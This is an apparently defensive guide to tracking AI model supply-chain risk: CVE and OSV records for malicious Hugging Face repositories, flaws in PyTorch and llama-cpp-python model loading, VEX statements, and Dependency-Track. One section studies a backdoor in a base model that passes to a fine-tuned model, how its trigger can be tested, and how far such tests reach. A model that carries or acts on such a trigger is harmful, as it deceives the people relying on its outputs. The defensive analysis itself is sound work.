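A CVE identifier helps a scanner only if the CVE record names the affected item in a form that matches the inventory. Matching is a problem for ordinary software too. At a CVE forum in July 2026, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect an upstream flaw to the products that contain it. According to the CVE Program's (2026) summary of the talk, poor mapping leads to false alarms and manual work. Olandt suggested putting the upstream source's package URL in the SBOM and querying it directly.

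This would work well for Hugging Face models. Brackwell's record for deployment A already contains the package URLs of `letters-7b` and `base-7b`, and the CVE Program is moving toward similar identifiers. The program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe changes to the affected-product fields in version 5.2.0 of the record format, which allows package URLs. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software, requires each record to identify the product by its repository or download. A Hugging Face address would meet that requirement.

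Versions are harder to specify. Library versions usually have an order, so a record can cover everything before 2.6, but commit hashes have no order of their own. If the template of `letters-7b` is bad in five successive commits, a record could give a range from the first bad commit to the fix, but a scanner would need the repository's history to determine that deployment A's commit lies between them. If Hugging Face has disabled the repository, the scanner can't get that history. The record should therefore list all five commit hashes in full, so that a scanner can match them without the history.

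### What an identifier would add for the malicious repositories of 2026

HiddenLayer, JFrog and Malspark published names, hashes or both for the malicious repositories of 2026. The useful test is whether an identifier would have let a defender do anything more. Suppose that OSV had added Hugging Face as a registry and somebody had written a malicious-package record on 7 May. Shortened, and with an invented number, it might have looked like this a day later:

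```json
{
  "id": "MAL-0000-0001",
  "modified": "2026-05-08T12:00:00Z",
  "summary": "Instructions lead users to run an infostealer",
  "affected": [
    { "package": {
        "ecosystem": "Hugging Face",
        "name": "Open-OSS/privacy-filter",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/Open-OSS/privacy-filter" },
      "ranges": [ { "type": "ECOSYSTEM",
        "events": [ { "introduced": "0" } ] } ] },
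    { "package": {
        "ecosystem": "Hugging Face",
        "name": "anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro" },
      "ranges": [ { "type": "ECOSYSTEM",
        "events": [ { "introduced": "0" } ] } ] }
  ]
}
```

The value "0" means that every version is affected. The biggest benefit of such a record is that a scanner could fetch it even if nobody at Brackwell had heard of HiddenLayer. When HiddenLayer found six more repositories the next day, the record's author could have added them under the same CVE number, and the scanner would have repeated the search automatically. With a blog post, an analyst has to notice that the list has grown.

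A CVE identifier would also link different people's reports on the same file. Without one, an analyst has to compare hashes to see that Malspark's report on timdedid and the later one about Ollama concern the same file. If the file already had an identifier, somebody could add the Ollama copy to its record, and Brackwell would have one ticket instead of two.

Brackwell could also cite the number when asking deployment C's provider whether the service had ever used anything in the record. The provider could answer in a machine-readable statement, since the formats for such statements refer to a flaw by its identifier.

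A MAL number would be enough for all of this, and its built-in advice to remove the package is right for a fake model. A CVE number mainly adds an obligation to act. If Brackwell's contracts or regulators set deadlines for fixing known CVEs, those deadlines would apply to a malicious model with a CVE number but may not apply to one with only a MAL number. Spring and colleagues made this point about federal agencies. It is a real advantage, though Brackwell could get the same result by changing one sentence in its own security policy.

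A CVE identifier would not have helped anyone find the data scientist's unrecorded download. The standard fields of CVE and OSV records identify packages by name and version, so the domains and file hashes that could be used to find it usually end up in free-form fields or in the linked advisory. A scanner that matches only package names ignores them. For the first Mir2k laptop, the published name would have worked as well as a CVE identifier.

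The load on the system would be modest if only confirmed cases got records. HiddenLayer's seven repositories, the thirteen that Hugging Face disabled in November and Malspark's five come to 25. Automatically numbering everything that a scanner flags would create far more records. Nguyen and colleagues worked from a list of nearly 17,000 flagged models, and people would learn to ignore the tickets if each of those models got one.

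Hugging Face is in the best position to write the records because it has the commit and file hashes of every repository it disables, including those that no outside firm has described. Until it or someone else publishes them as a feed, a Brackwell analyst can keep a file in the same format, add the names and hashes from each advisory by hand, and run a nightly script that compares the file with the inventory and with the Hugging Face caches on the company's machines.

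## Flaws in model-loading software and statements of exploitability

Flaws in model-loading software get ordinary CVE numbers, and a scanner can find the affected library in an SBOM. Whether a flaw endangers a particular service often depends on which model files the service opens, and an AIBOM can record those files.

### The flaw in PyTorch's safe loading mode

Programs that use PyTorch open saved checkpoints with the function `torch.load`. These checkpoints are usually pickle files, which can run commands, so PyTorch has a setting, `weights_only=True`, that is meant to accept only plain data. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a crafted file could run commands even with this setting, which PyTorch's documentation had treated as safe. The flaw became CVE-2025-32434 in April 2025. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) lists every version through 2.5.1 as affected and 2.6.0 as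 the first fixed version.

The advisory includes the package URL `pkg:pypi/torch`, so a scanner can find a match, but it can still be wrong about whether the flaw has been fixed. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) links to Debian's own security update for PyTorch. Debian usually repairs the older version it already distributes, so a machine with the repaired package still has a version number below 2.6.0. A scanner that checks only PyTorch's own version numbers will report that machine as vulnerable.

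Upgrading also fixes only this flaw. A pickle file loaded with `weights_only=False` can run commands in any version of PyTorch. This CVE doesn't cover that behaviour because it is documented, so a scanner won't flag a service that uses PyTorch 2.6 with that setting.

An inventory should therefore record the setting and the version, not conclusions such as "safe loading: yes". That entry would have been consistent with PyTorch's own advice in March 2025, but a month later it would have been wrong, even though the service had not changed.

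### Chat templates in llama-cpp-python

The library llama-cpp-python lets Python programs run GGUF models through llama.cpp. Versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 processed a model's chat template with Jinja2, a general template engine, without turning on Jinja2's restricted mode, so a malicious template could run any command that the program itself could run. The GitHub Advisory Database's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection* (2024) lists the flaw as CVE-2024-34359 and gives 0.2.72 as the first fixed version.

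The Mir2k and timdedid templates needed a user or an agent to act on the text they added. In a vulnerable version of llama-cpp-python, a template needs no such help. But the code in the advisory shows that the library runs the file's template only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The calling program has neither chosen a chat format nor supplied its own handler for formatting chats.
2. The GGUF file contains a template.
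3. The library doesn't recognize the template as one of the common formats. If it does, it uses its own code for that format.
4. The program asks for a chat reply. Loading the model isn't enough.

The third condition gives little protection, because a template containing an attacker's code is unlikely to match a common format. The first condition is more useful, because a program that always sets the format to ChatML never runs the template in the file.

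MITRE's *CVE-2024-34359* includes a May 2024 assessment that a demonstration of the attack was public but that attackers couldn't easily automate it. That fits the conditions above, since somebody has to load the attacker's model and chat with it.

### Which service to fix first

Suppose Brackwell's scanner searches the company's SBOMs for PyTorch versions below 2.6.0 and finds three systems. OpenCVE lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, so all three tickets are marked critical. The AIBOM records and start-up logs separate them:

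| System | PyTorch | Files it loads | Source | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment A | 2.5.1 | Safetensors | One pinned revision | Upgrade at the next release |
| Deployment B | 2.5.1 | Safetensors so far | Newest revision at each restart | Upgrade this week |
| Fine-tuning server | 2.4.1 | Pickle checkpoints | Many public repositories | Upgrade today and investigate |

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues more generally that provenance and configuration data make it easier to judge whether a vulnerability applies. The claim holds for these two flaws, but some of the relevant data is harder to record. File names, sources and template hashes have obvious places in an AIBOM, but `weights_only` and the chat format are arguments in a program's code. Brackwell would have to add them as custom properties or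 search the source code for them.

For a company with three affected systems, upgrading all of them may take less time than ranking them. The AIBOM is more useful for investigating whether anyone exploited the flaw before the upgrade. For the fine-tuning server, the analyst needs a list of every pickle file the server loaded while running 2.4.1, with each file's source and hash, which the SBOM does not contain.

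### The four statuses and five justifications

A software supplier often ships a vulnerable library that nobody can attack through its product. Customers' scanners flag the library, and the customers ask the supplier about it. In *Signal in the Noise* (2026), an interview study by the Open Source Security Foundation, Microsoft reports that flaws in common libraries such as curl bring it hundreds of unnecessary support tickets. With VEX, the supplier can state once, in a form that scanners can read, that the flaw is not exploitable in its product.

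CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) defines a statement as one status for one vulnerability in one or more products. There are four statuses:

- `not_affected`: the vulnerability doesn't affect the product, and nobody needs to do anything. The author must give a reason.
- `affected`: the author recommends some action and must describe it.
- `fixed`: the listed product contains a fix.
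- `under_investigation`: the author hasn't reached a conclusion yet.

No status applies by default, so if a supplier has published nothing about a product, customers can't infer that it is safe. A `fixed` status also doesn't rule out an earlier attack. A service that moved to PyTorch 2.6 in June gets that status even if someone attacked it in May.

The reason for `not_affected` can be free text, called an impact statement, or one of five standard justifications. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) explains each justification with examples from ordinary software. The right-hand column applies the justifications to the PyTorch flaw.

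| Justification | Example from CISA | A PyTorch equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| `component_not_present` | A product with no Java code can't have the Log4j flaw | The service runs an exported model and doesn't include PyTorch |
| `vulnerable_code_not_present` | The compiler removed the faulty function | The supplier's own build of PyTorch leaves out `torch.load` |
| `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | An application uses OpenSSL only for random numbers, so it never reaches the Heartbleed flaw | The service never calls `torch.load` |
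| `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | The product has closed the network ports that an attack needs, and users can't open them | `torch.load` opens a single file, which the supplier made and built into the product |
| `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | A built-in firewall that users can't change blocks the attack | The service compares each file with a fixed list of hashes before opening it |

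The last two are easy to confuse. The author chooses "cannot be controlled" if an attacker can't influence the vulnerable code, and "inline mitigations" if the attacker can reach the code but another part of the product always stops the attack. For "inline mitigations", CISA requires that the protection completely prevent exploitation by known methods and that users be unable to switch it off, so a firewall rule that Brackwell's administrators can edit doesn't qualify.

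For the llama-cpp-python flaw, a small change in a program's code can change which justification applies. If the program sets the format to ChatML, the vulnerable code never runs, so it isn't in the execute path. If an engineer instead builds a handler from a template she has reviewed, the unrestricted engine does run, but an attacker can't control its input.

### Who may issue a statement

Anyone can write a VEX statement, not just the supplier, but CISA requires the author to be a person or an organization. A tool can be listed only as the means of producing the statement. Brackwell can therefore write statements about its own services, and a security firm can write one about somebody else's product. For deployment C, only the provider has the evidence needed to support a statement.

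CISA describes every field as an assertion that the reader may accept or reject, but readers have little basis for deciding. OpenSSF found no common way to look up statements and no agreed method of signing and checking statements in all the formats. Many companies decide whether to trust a file by where it is hosted. OpenSSF interviewed mostly large vendors, which presumably have more resources for this than their customers do.

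A false `not_affected` statement is worse than no statement, because a scanner that accepts it closes a ticket that somebody should have read. Brackwell could reasonably let its scanner automatically accept statements from a short list of suppliers, each for its own products only, and send all other statements to an analyst.

### OpenVEX, CSAF and CycloneDX

Most of these statements use one of three formats. OpenVEX, the smallest, is a plain list of statements that usually identify products by package URL. CSAF (Common Security Advisory Framework) is a standard for full security advisories, and VEX is one of its profiles. Version 2.0 became an OASIS standard in 2022, and OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026) was still a committee draft in February. CycloneDX can hold the statements and the inventory in one file. SPDX 3 also supports VEX, through relationships between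 a vulnerability and a product.

| | OpenVEX | CSAF | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not affected" | `status: not_affected` | Product listed under `known_not_affected` | `analysis.state: not_affected` |
| Reason | The five justifications | The same five, as a `flags` label | Nine justifications of its own |
| Product | Usually a package URL | Entry in a product tree | Reference to a component |
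| Can include the inventory | No | No | Yes |

DevGuard's *CSAF & VEX Standards* explains that CSAF, unlike CycloneDX, lets an author give the same library two statuses depending on how the product reaches it. This difference matters for large Python applications. For example, if Brackwell's own code in deployment A never calls `torch.load` but a testing library in the same container does, a CSAF file can record both facts. CycloneDX has one entry per component, so DevGuard's software keeps only the decision with the higher remaining risk when it exports to that format.

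CycloneDX's nine justifications are more specific than CISA's five. Checkmarx's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* defines `requires_configuration` as a flaw that depends on an option being set or unset. That describes the llama-cpp-python case well. But converting statements between formats means translating the labels, and some have no exact counterpart. For example, `protected_at_perimeter` covers attacks that a network boundary blocks, whereas CISA's nearest justification requires a protection built into the product.

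Putting exploitability statements and the inventory in one file also has a drawback: an inventory describes one build and rarely changes, while the status of a vulnerability can change every week. OpenSSF reports that the usual advice is to keep them in separate files.

### A statement for a service that loads only safetensors

Deployment A runs PyTorch 2.5.1 but loads its model from a safetensors file without using `torch.load`. In OpenVEX, Brackwell's statement could look like the example below, although a complete file would also begin with two web addresses, one for the format and one for the document.

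```json
{
  "author": "Brackwell Mutual security team",
  "timestamp": "2026-06-03T09:00:00Z",
  "version": 1,
  "statements": [ {
    "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2025-32434" },
    "products": [ {
      "@id": "pkg:oci/letter-summary@sha256%3A4be07d19c5a28f6e3310d7b94ac852fe06917cd3e85ba42f9016dc73ab5e284f",
      "subcomponents": [ { "@id": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1" } ]
    } ],
    "status": "not_affected",
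    "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
    "impact_statement": "Loads letters-7b at revision 3f9c1e7a from safetensors only. No call to torch.load in start-up or operation."
  } ]
}
```

The product is one exact container image, and the vulnerable PyTorch 2.5.1 is a subcomponent of it. The statement covers only PyTorch's use in this image, and version 2.5.1 remains vulnerable in general.

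Engineers need more evidence than a list of the model's files to state that a flaw in `torch.load` is not exploitable. The transformers library can fall back to a pickle file when it finds no safetensors file, so the loading code should set `use_safetensors=True`, which produces an error instead. Engineers also have to search every installed package for `torch.load`, because a library may use it to read a cache or an adapter. A text search may miss a call, because Python programs can choose functions while they run. For Go programs, govulncheck traces which functions a program calls and writes an OpenVEX statement if none of them is vulnerable.

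Engineers can test the claim by replacing `torch.load` in a copy of the service with a function that writes a log entry and stops the program. They then restart the service, load every adapter it uses and run a day's worth of old letters through it. If the replacement function never runs, the claim has good support, though the test covers only what the service did during the run. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that writes statements of exploitability from run-time evidence.

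Several ordinary changes would make the statement false. An engineer might remove `use_safetensors=True` to get an older model working, or add a library that reads `.pt` files. Either change produces a new image with a new hash, so a statement tied to the old hash no longer matches and the scanner raises the alert again. This is a good reason to identify the product by hash rather than by name.

Other changes do not alter the image. If an operator puts an adapter in pickle format on the shared disk and the service loads it at the next restart, the hash still matches but the statement is wrong. Brackwell can catch this by logging the format of every file at start-up. A script can then change the status to `under_investigation` whenever the log shows a file that is not in safetensors format.

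The team could instead install PyTorch 2.6. For one internal service, that is probably less work than gathering the evidence and keeping it current. The statement is worth writing if an upgrade would break the service, or if hundreds of customers run the same image and would otherwise each have to investigate.

### A statement for a backdoor in the weights

The format for statements of exploitability can cover the backdoor in `base-7b`, from which `example-lab` made the model in deployment A. CISA lets the author of a statement make up a vulnerability identifier, so the statement doesn't depend on the dispute over CVEs for models. The product identifier can be a commit or a hash.

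Three of the statuses are straightforward. `affected` fits a deployment that uses the model, `fixed` fits a retrained version from which the maker has demonstrably removed the backdoor, and `under_investigation` fits the days after the disclosure. `not_affected` is harder to use because Brackwell has to choose a justification for it.

The justification `component_not_present` is sound for a deployment with an unrelated model, but it would be misleading for deployment A. The `base-7b` file isn't in that deployment, so an automatic check for its name or hash would support the claim, yet the weights of `letters-7b` began as those of `base-7b`. Anyone who uses this justification for a model has to check the model's lineage first, including any merges.

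The next justification, `vulnerable_code_not_present`, applies if the deployment uses a revision from before the attacker added the backdoor. CISA gives the same example for software, where a later version introduced the flaw. The justification doesn't hold for a backdoored model that has been fine-tuned, because further training may weaken the backdoor without removing it. An engineer can show that a compiler removed a function, but nobody can identify the weights that make up a backdoor and show that they are gone.

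`vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` applies only when the program never reaches the vulnerable code. A spare copy of a model file on disk meets this condition, and so does an adapter that the service never loads. A model in use does not, because most language models use nearly all their weights to produce every word. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each word, but the input determines which ones, and an attacker may control the input.

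The justification `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` depends on who can put the trigger in the model's input. It is plausible if the model reads only numbers from the company's own database and the trigger is an English phrase. Deployment A reads letters from the public, so anyone can send it the trigger. Restricting who can supply input doesn't help if the trigger is something common, such as a date or an everyday phrase, because it will turn up without an attacker.

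The remaining justification is `inline_mitigations_already_exist`. Brackwell could delete the known trigger phrase from every letter, but an attacker might misspell it or split it across two lines, and the backdoor might still respond. Limiting the model's output is more dependable. One of CISA's examples of this justification is a component whose output and effects the product can verify. Deployment B only assigns mail to departments, so Brackwell can reject any answer that isn't on its list. The backdoor could still send a complaint to the wrong department, which might be what an attacker wanted. CISA requires the mitigation to prevent exploitation completely, and this limit only reduces the possible harm.

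The justifications thus apply to a backdoor when the bad weights are absent or unused, or when nobody can supply the trigger. Brackwell cannot use them in the more common case, where the model is in use and seems to behave well.

### What a failed trigger test can support

If the researcher has published the trigger, Brackwell can put it into many different letters and count how often the model misbehaves. If it never does in 300 tests, the true rate is below about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who sent 1,000 letters would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%.

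To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of success, Brackwell would need to run about 58,000 tests without a single success. A computer can run that many on a model of this size. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what an attacker would send. The second assumption is doubtful, and if the trigger is secret, no number of tests supports the claim.

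CISA's rules would allow a `not_affected` statement without any of the five justifications if its author writes an impact statement. Brackwell could write "trigger failed in 58,000 tests" there, and the file would be valid but misleading, because `not_affected` means that no action is needed. DevGuard's *Prove a Finding Is Not Exploitable* distinguishes code that can never run from a risk that somebody has accepted. Even a very large test in which the trigger fails belongs in the second category.

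A more honest statement for deployment A keeps the status `affected` and puts the restrictions in the action statement:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": {
    "name": "BRACKWELL-2026-03",
    "description": "Trigger phrase causes false summaries. Backdoor inherited from example-lab/base-7b."
  },
  "products": [ {
    "@id": "pkg:oci/letter-summary@sha256%3A4be07d19c5a28f6e3310d7b94ac852fe06917cd3e85ba42f9016dc73ab5e284f",
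    "subcomponents": [ {
      "@id": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/letters-7b@3f9c1e7a5b2d4860c1f7e93ab6d504287ce1f09b"
    } ]
  } ],
  "status": "affected",
  "action_statement": "Replace the model by 30 June. Until then, staff compare each summary with the letter before paying a claim."
}
```

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) adds the statuses "Affected: Mitigated" and "Affected: Requires Review" between the two extremes. These would suit this case, but a tool built for CISA's four statuses wouldn't recognize them.

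CycloneDX 2.0 may offer a better place for test results. CycloneDX plans to let authors attach to each decision the method of analysis, their confidence in it and the evidence. For a trigger test, the evidence should include the trigger, the number and type of inputs, the model's commit, its precision and the chat template. The new version will also be able to hold conflicting claims from different authors, which would be useful if `example-lab` declared `letters-7b` clean and an outside researcher disagreed.

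### AIVEX and similar proposals

The best-known proposal for extending VEX to AI is AIVEX, by Devashri Datta, a security architect at NVIDIA who works on it as an independent researcher. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat* describes it as an addition to CycloneDX's VEX fields. The new fields would cover a model's provenance, the ways to attack it while it runs, its stage of development or use, and whether it has a safety-critical function. A companion method called SRIL (safety relevance interpretation layer) produces the ratings for these fields.

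Datta's main example compares a flaw with a severity of 9.8 in an office dashboard to one with a severity of 5.2 in the sensor software of a delivery robot that works among the public. A team that follows the scores will repair the dashboard first, although the robot could injure someone. VEX doesn't correct this, because it covers whether an attacker can exploit a flaw, not what would happen if one did. In an article for Anchore, Datta adds that teams now interpret VEX statements differently, and that a shared layer would make their decisions consistent.

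The example is persuasive about severity scores but is a weaker argument for a new VEX format. CVSS 4.0, the current version of the scoring system, already lets a product's user adjust a score for local conditions and account for human safety. The consequences also depend on the deployment. The maker of a vision model can't know whether a customer will put it in a robot or a photo album, so the customer would have to fill in the most important fields. Datta acknowledges that the ratings take manual work.

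AIVEX also conflicts with OpenSSF's position on VEX in general. OpenSSF wants VEX to describe exploitability and not become a policy tool for ignoring issues, because mixing the two makes the data harder to trust. AIVEX produces policy decisions such as "remediate now", "defer" and "monitor". If a supplier's file contained "defer", a customer couldn't tell whether the supplier had found the flaw harmless or just found it inconvenient to fix.

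The proposal also seems to be still in development. In *Why Traditional SBOMs Are No Longer Enough in the AI Age*, an August interview with McCann, Datta presented AIVEX as a record of behavioural risks such as prompt injection and tool misuse, which is a different purpose from ranking repairs by their effect on safety. Datta told SecurityWeek that the CycloneDX working group was actively considering AIVEX and that the software company Flexera was about to ship SRIL to customers. *Safety Relevance Metadata for Automotive / Functional-Safety SBOMs*, which Datta posted to an automotive software mailing list, describes the related safety work as proposals and discussions with several standards groups.

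AIVEX would help Brackwell record where the backdoored model in deployment A came from and how much harm a false summary could do. Those facts might justify replacing the model in deployment A before the one in deployment B, but they wouldn't show whether the backdoor still works. The five justifications can't express that either.

*LLM-VEX*, a project at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, is closer to that problem. It is meant to identify types of vulnerability specific to language models and add records for them to VEX, producing a draft specification and a prototype. A useful draft would need a way to state that a known trigger had failed in a given number of tests on one exact model, without calling the model unaffected.

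## What Dependency-Track and similar platforms do with a model's record

Brackwell has three deployments, so it could keep its inventory records and exploitability statements in a folder. Companies with hundreds of systems usually load such files into a platform that compares every record with newly published advisories. OWASP Dependency-Track is a free platform of this kind from the foundation that also produces CycloneDX. Dependency-Track's *An intelligent component analysis platform* reports a community of more than 20,000 organizations.

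A platform that can store a model's record can't necessarily find it in a search or raise an alert about it, and a vendor that promises to "track" AI models may mean only that its product stores their records. Dependency-Track can store a model's record and find it by name or hash. But its documented vulnerability sources don't appear to cover Hugging Face models, so it is unlikely to alert anyone to a bad one unless the team has written its own advisory or rule.

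### Uploading deployment A's record

Dependency-Track groups components into projects. For Brackwell, it makes sense to have one project per deployment and a new project version for each build. The build script sends the record to Dependency-Track with the project's name and version. The same request can create a missing project, mark a version as the latest and attach tags, as shown in *client-go* (2025), Dependency-Track's official library for Go programs. A tag such as `owner-claims-team` could record who runs the deployment, which CycloneDX has no standard field for.

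Dependency-Track (2024) began checking uploaded files against the CycloneDX schema in version 4.11. Deployment A's record declares CycloneDX 1.7, which Dependency-Track has supported since version 5.1. On an older installation, Brackwell could declare CycloneDX 1.6 instead, which has every field the record uses. The check catches only malformed files, so deployment B's record also passes, although it gives only the model's name.

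### Which fields Dependency-Track keeps

The Go library shows a stored component from outside, with fields for its type (called `classifier`), name, version, package URL, twelve kinds of hash, licence and links to external documents. The component has no fields for a model card, a pedigree or a dataset.

| Part of deployment A's record | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Type, name, and package URL with commit | Kept |
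| Hashes of the weights and chat template | Kept, if the parser keeps components nested inside others |
| Ancestor `base-7b` | Dropped |
| Model card, with its reference to the dataset | Dropped |
| Dataset `public-letters` | Kept as a separate component, with no link to the model |
| Custom properties, if Brackwell adds any | Kept |

The "dropped" entries are an inference from the Go library, which covers mainly the parts of the platform that its users have asked for. This version of the library dates from May 2025, before version 5 of the platform. It has no field for custom properties, although Dependency-Track has supported them since version 4.11. Brackwell can check its own installation in ten minutes by uploading the record, exporting the project and comparing the two files.

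If Dependency-Track does drop the ancestor, it loses the only field that connected deployment A to the backdoor in `base-7b`, and a search for `base-7b` would return nothing. A fuller record would lose more. In the text-to-speech example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, the ancestor's entry links to the ancestor's own inventory file, so an analyst could trace the lineage back another generation. That link would also be lost because it is inside the `pedigree` field.

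A plain text search of the original files would find the ancestor:

```
grep -rl "example-lab/base-7b" inventory/
```

This command lists every file in the folder that contains the name, wherever the name appears in the file. It therefore works better than the platform for tracing lineage, so Brackwell should keep the original files after uploading them.

Brackwell could also list `base-7b` as an ordinary component of deployment A, with a custom property marking it as an ancestor. Dependency-Track would then store it and compare it with advisories, but some alerts would be wrong. For example, if the original `base-7b` repository contained a malicious pickle file, Dependency-Track would flag deployment A, which never loaded that file. An analyst can dismiss such an alert in a minute by reading the property, whereas nobody would notice an alert that was never raised.

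### Why a bad model usually raises no alert

By default, Dependency-Track downloads new vulnerability records once a day, according to its *Vulnerability Datasources*. It then compares them with its stored components. If an advisory identifies a package by its package URL, the type, namespace and name must exactly match the component's before Dependency-Track compares versions, according to its *About vulnerability data sources*. To match deployment A, such an advisory would need the type `huggingface`, the namespace `example-lab` and the name `letters-7b`.

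Nothing in these rules excludes models, but there are hardly any advisories for them to match:

| Source | How it identifies products | Can it match `pkg:huggingface/…`? |
|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database | CPE, an older naming scheme based on vendor and product | No |
| GitHub advisories and OSV | Package URL | Only if they add Hugging Face, which neither had done in 2025 |
| OSS Index and Snyk | Package URL, for a fixed list of package types | No, `huggingface` is on neither list |
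| Trivy | Package URL | Unlikely, since its options cover only code libraries and operating-system packages |
| VulnDB | CPE | No |

The last three rows are outside services that a team can switch on. Dependency-Track's *Vulnerability Analyzers* lists the package types that OSS Index and Snyk accept. Version 5.1 added Japan Vulnerability Notes and the security company Checkmarx as sources, but the 5.1 announcement doesn't connect either of them with models. If OSV started to cover Hugging Face, Brackwell might still have to select it, because Dependency-Track lets operators choose which of OSV's package types to download.

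Dependency-Track can't match any advisory to the model in Deployment B, because it skips components that have neither a package URL nor a CPE name, and the model's entry has only the name `example-lab/letters-7b`. The project page would show no vulnerabilities for the model, just as it would if Dependency-Track had checked it and found none. Brackwell should therefore run a regular report of model components without a package URL.

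Records from automatic tools can have the same gap. In the plan for GGUF files that Syft developer spiffcs (2025) posted, for example, the sample record has an empty package URL. If Syft still leaves that field empty, Dependency-Track will store every GGUF model Syft finds but skip them all during matching.

### Alerts for the software around the model

Dependency-Track works as intended for the libraries in deployment A's container. The record for PyTorch 2.5.1 has the package URL `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1`, which matches GitHub's advisory for the flaw in `torch.load`. According to Dependency-Track's *Vulnerability analysis*, the platform combines the results from all its sources, saves each match as a finding and sends a notification for each new one. If a source still fails after several attempts, Dependency-Track keeps that source's earlier findings, since a failed check doesn't mean that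 the flaw is gone.

Version 5.1 also flags findings that attackers are known to be exploiting, using catalogues kept by CISA and by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and optionally one kept by the security firm VulnCheck. A team with thousands of open findings can use the flag to decide what to fix first. But Dependency-Track matches findings to the catalogues by CVE identifier, or by another identifier linked to one, so a malicious model without a CVE number can't get the flag, even if it is being used to steal passwords.

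Version 5.1 can also export VEX decisions about individual components, a change that is more useful for models. Earlier versions exported every decision as a statement about the whole project, so they couldn't show that one vulnerability affected several components differently. If deployment A loaded both `letters-7b` and an unrelated classifier, Brackwell could now export a statement that the backdoor affects `letters-7b` but not the classifier. Version 5.1 is also less strict when it imports statements from other tools, which previously failed if the two tools used different names for the vulnerability's source.

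### The hash check doesn't cover model hubs

In June 2026 Dependency-Track released version 5.0, which rebuilt the platform to run on several servers at once. The announcement reports single installations with more than 250,000 SBOMs. It also calls the platform a "natural place" to inventory AI models, but this is an ambition rather than a new feature. The current product page lists what Dependency-Track inventories, from libraries to firmware, and doesn't include AI models.

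Dependency-Track 5.0 added a check that compares the hashes in an inventory record with those that the package's registry publishes, and flags any difference. According to *About component integrity verification*, the check covers only the Maven (Java), npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python) registries. A Hugging Face model would show the status "No repository hash", however many hashes Brackwell had recorded. A rule for failed checks wouldn't flag the model, because Dependency-Track counts only a confirmed difference as a failure.

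Extending the check to Hugging Face seems feasible, since the hub already stores a SHA-256 hash for each large file. It would help if a stranger took over an abandoned account name. Deployment A's recorded hashes would no longer match the files under that name, and Brackwell would learn that something had changed. But the check wouldn't have caught Mir2k's models, because it tests whether a company has the file that the registry serves, and everyone who downloaded those models did.

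### Searching by name and flagging by hash

Analysts can use Dependency-Track's Component Search view to search for components across every project by name, package URL or hash. A search for `letters-7b` finds deployments A and B. A search for the template's SHA-256 hash finds deployment A if the upload kept the nested components. A search for the dataset's name also finds deployment A, but if the project contained several models, the analyst would have to open the original file to see which one had used the data.

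Somebody has to run a search, so a team that wants automatic alerts can write a policy, a rule that Dependency-Track applies to every component. The component identity page in the version 4 documentation describes policies that match a name, a package URL or a file hash, and suggests using them to identify known malicious components. Version 5 has a new policy engine, so a team should test its old rules after upgrading.

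A hash policy suits the GGUF cases. Brackwell could enter the SHA-256 hashes that Malspark published, and Dependency-Track would flag any component with a matching hash, including the Ollama copy with the different name. The component doesn't need a package URL, but its record must include a SHA-256 hash of the whole file, which Syft's GGUF records don't contain.

A policy that matches on the model's name could cover deployment B, which the vulnerability matching skips. It would produce irrelevant alerts, because every commit shares the name `letters-7b`, but it is the only automatic alert available for a model with no other identifier.

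### A private advisory for a removed model

Dependency-Track also lets a team write its own vulnerability records. Suppose that on 8 May 2026 a Brackwell analyst wants to enter HiddenLayer's advisory on the fake Privacy Filter. Dependency-Track's *Managing private vulnerabilities* explains that the analyst needs the vulnerability management permission and creates the record from the Vulnerabilities page. The main entries could be these:

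| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BRACKWELL-2026-01 |
| Title | Infostealer in fake Privacy Filter and related repositories |
| Severity | Critical |
| Recommendation | Isolate any machine that ran a file from these repositories. Keep the Hugging Face cache as evidence. |
| Reference | HiddenLayer's advisory |
| Affected components | `pkg:huggingface/Open-OSS/privacy-filter` and the six `anthfu` repositories |

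The analyst has to copy the package URLs with the right capitalization, because the match is exact. An entry for `open-oss` might match nothing. The exact match also prevents false alarms for projects that use the real `openai/privacy-filter`.

According to Dependency-Track's *Private vulnerability repository*, each affected component needs either one exact version or a range of versions. HiddenLayer published no commit hashes, so the analyst wants to mark every version as affected, but the documentation doesn't mention an "all versions" option. A range of "0 or higher" may not work as a substitute, because commit hashes aren't numbers.

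Dependency-Track's notes for version 4.14 list the package types whose versions it compares using type-specific rules, and Hugging Face isn't one of them. The platform presumably falls back on a generic method for commit hashes. Whether that method ranks a hash beginning with `b` above or below 0 isn't documented, so the analyst should test it by creating a project called `advisory-test` with two invented components. Both have the fake repository's package URL, but one has a commit hash that begins with a digit and the other has one that begins with a letter. If both raise an alert, the range works. If only one does, the analyst can use a name policy instead.

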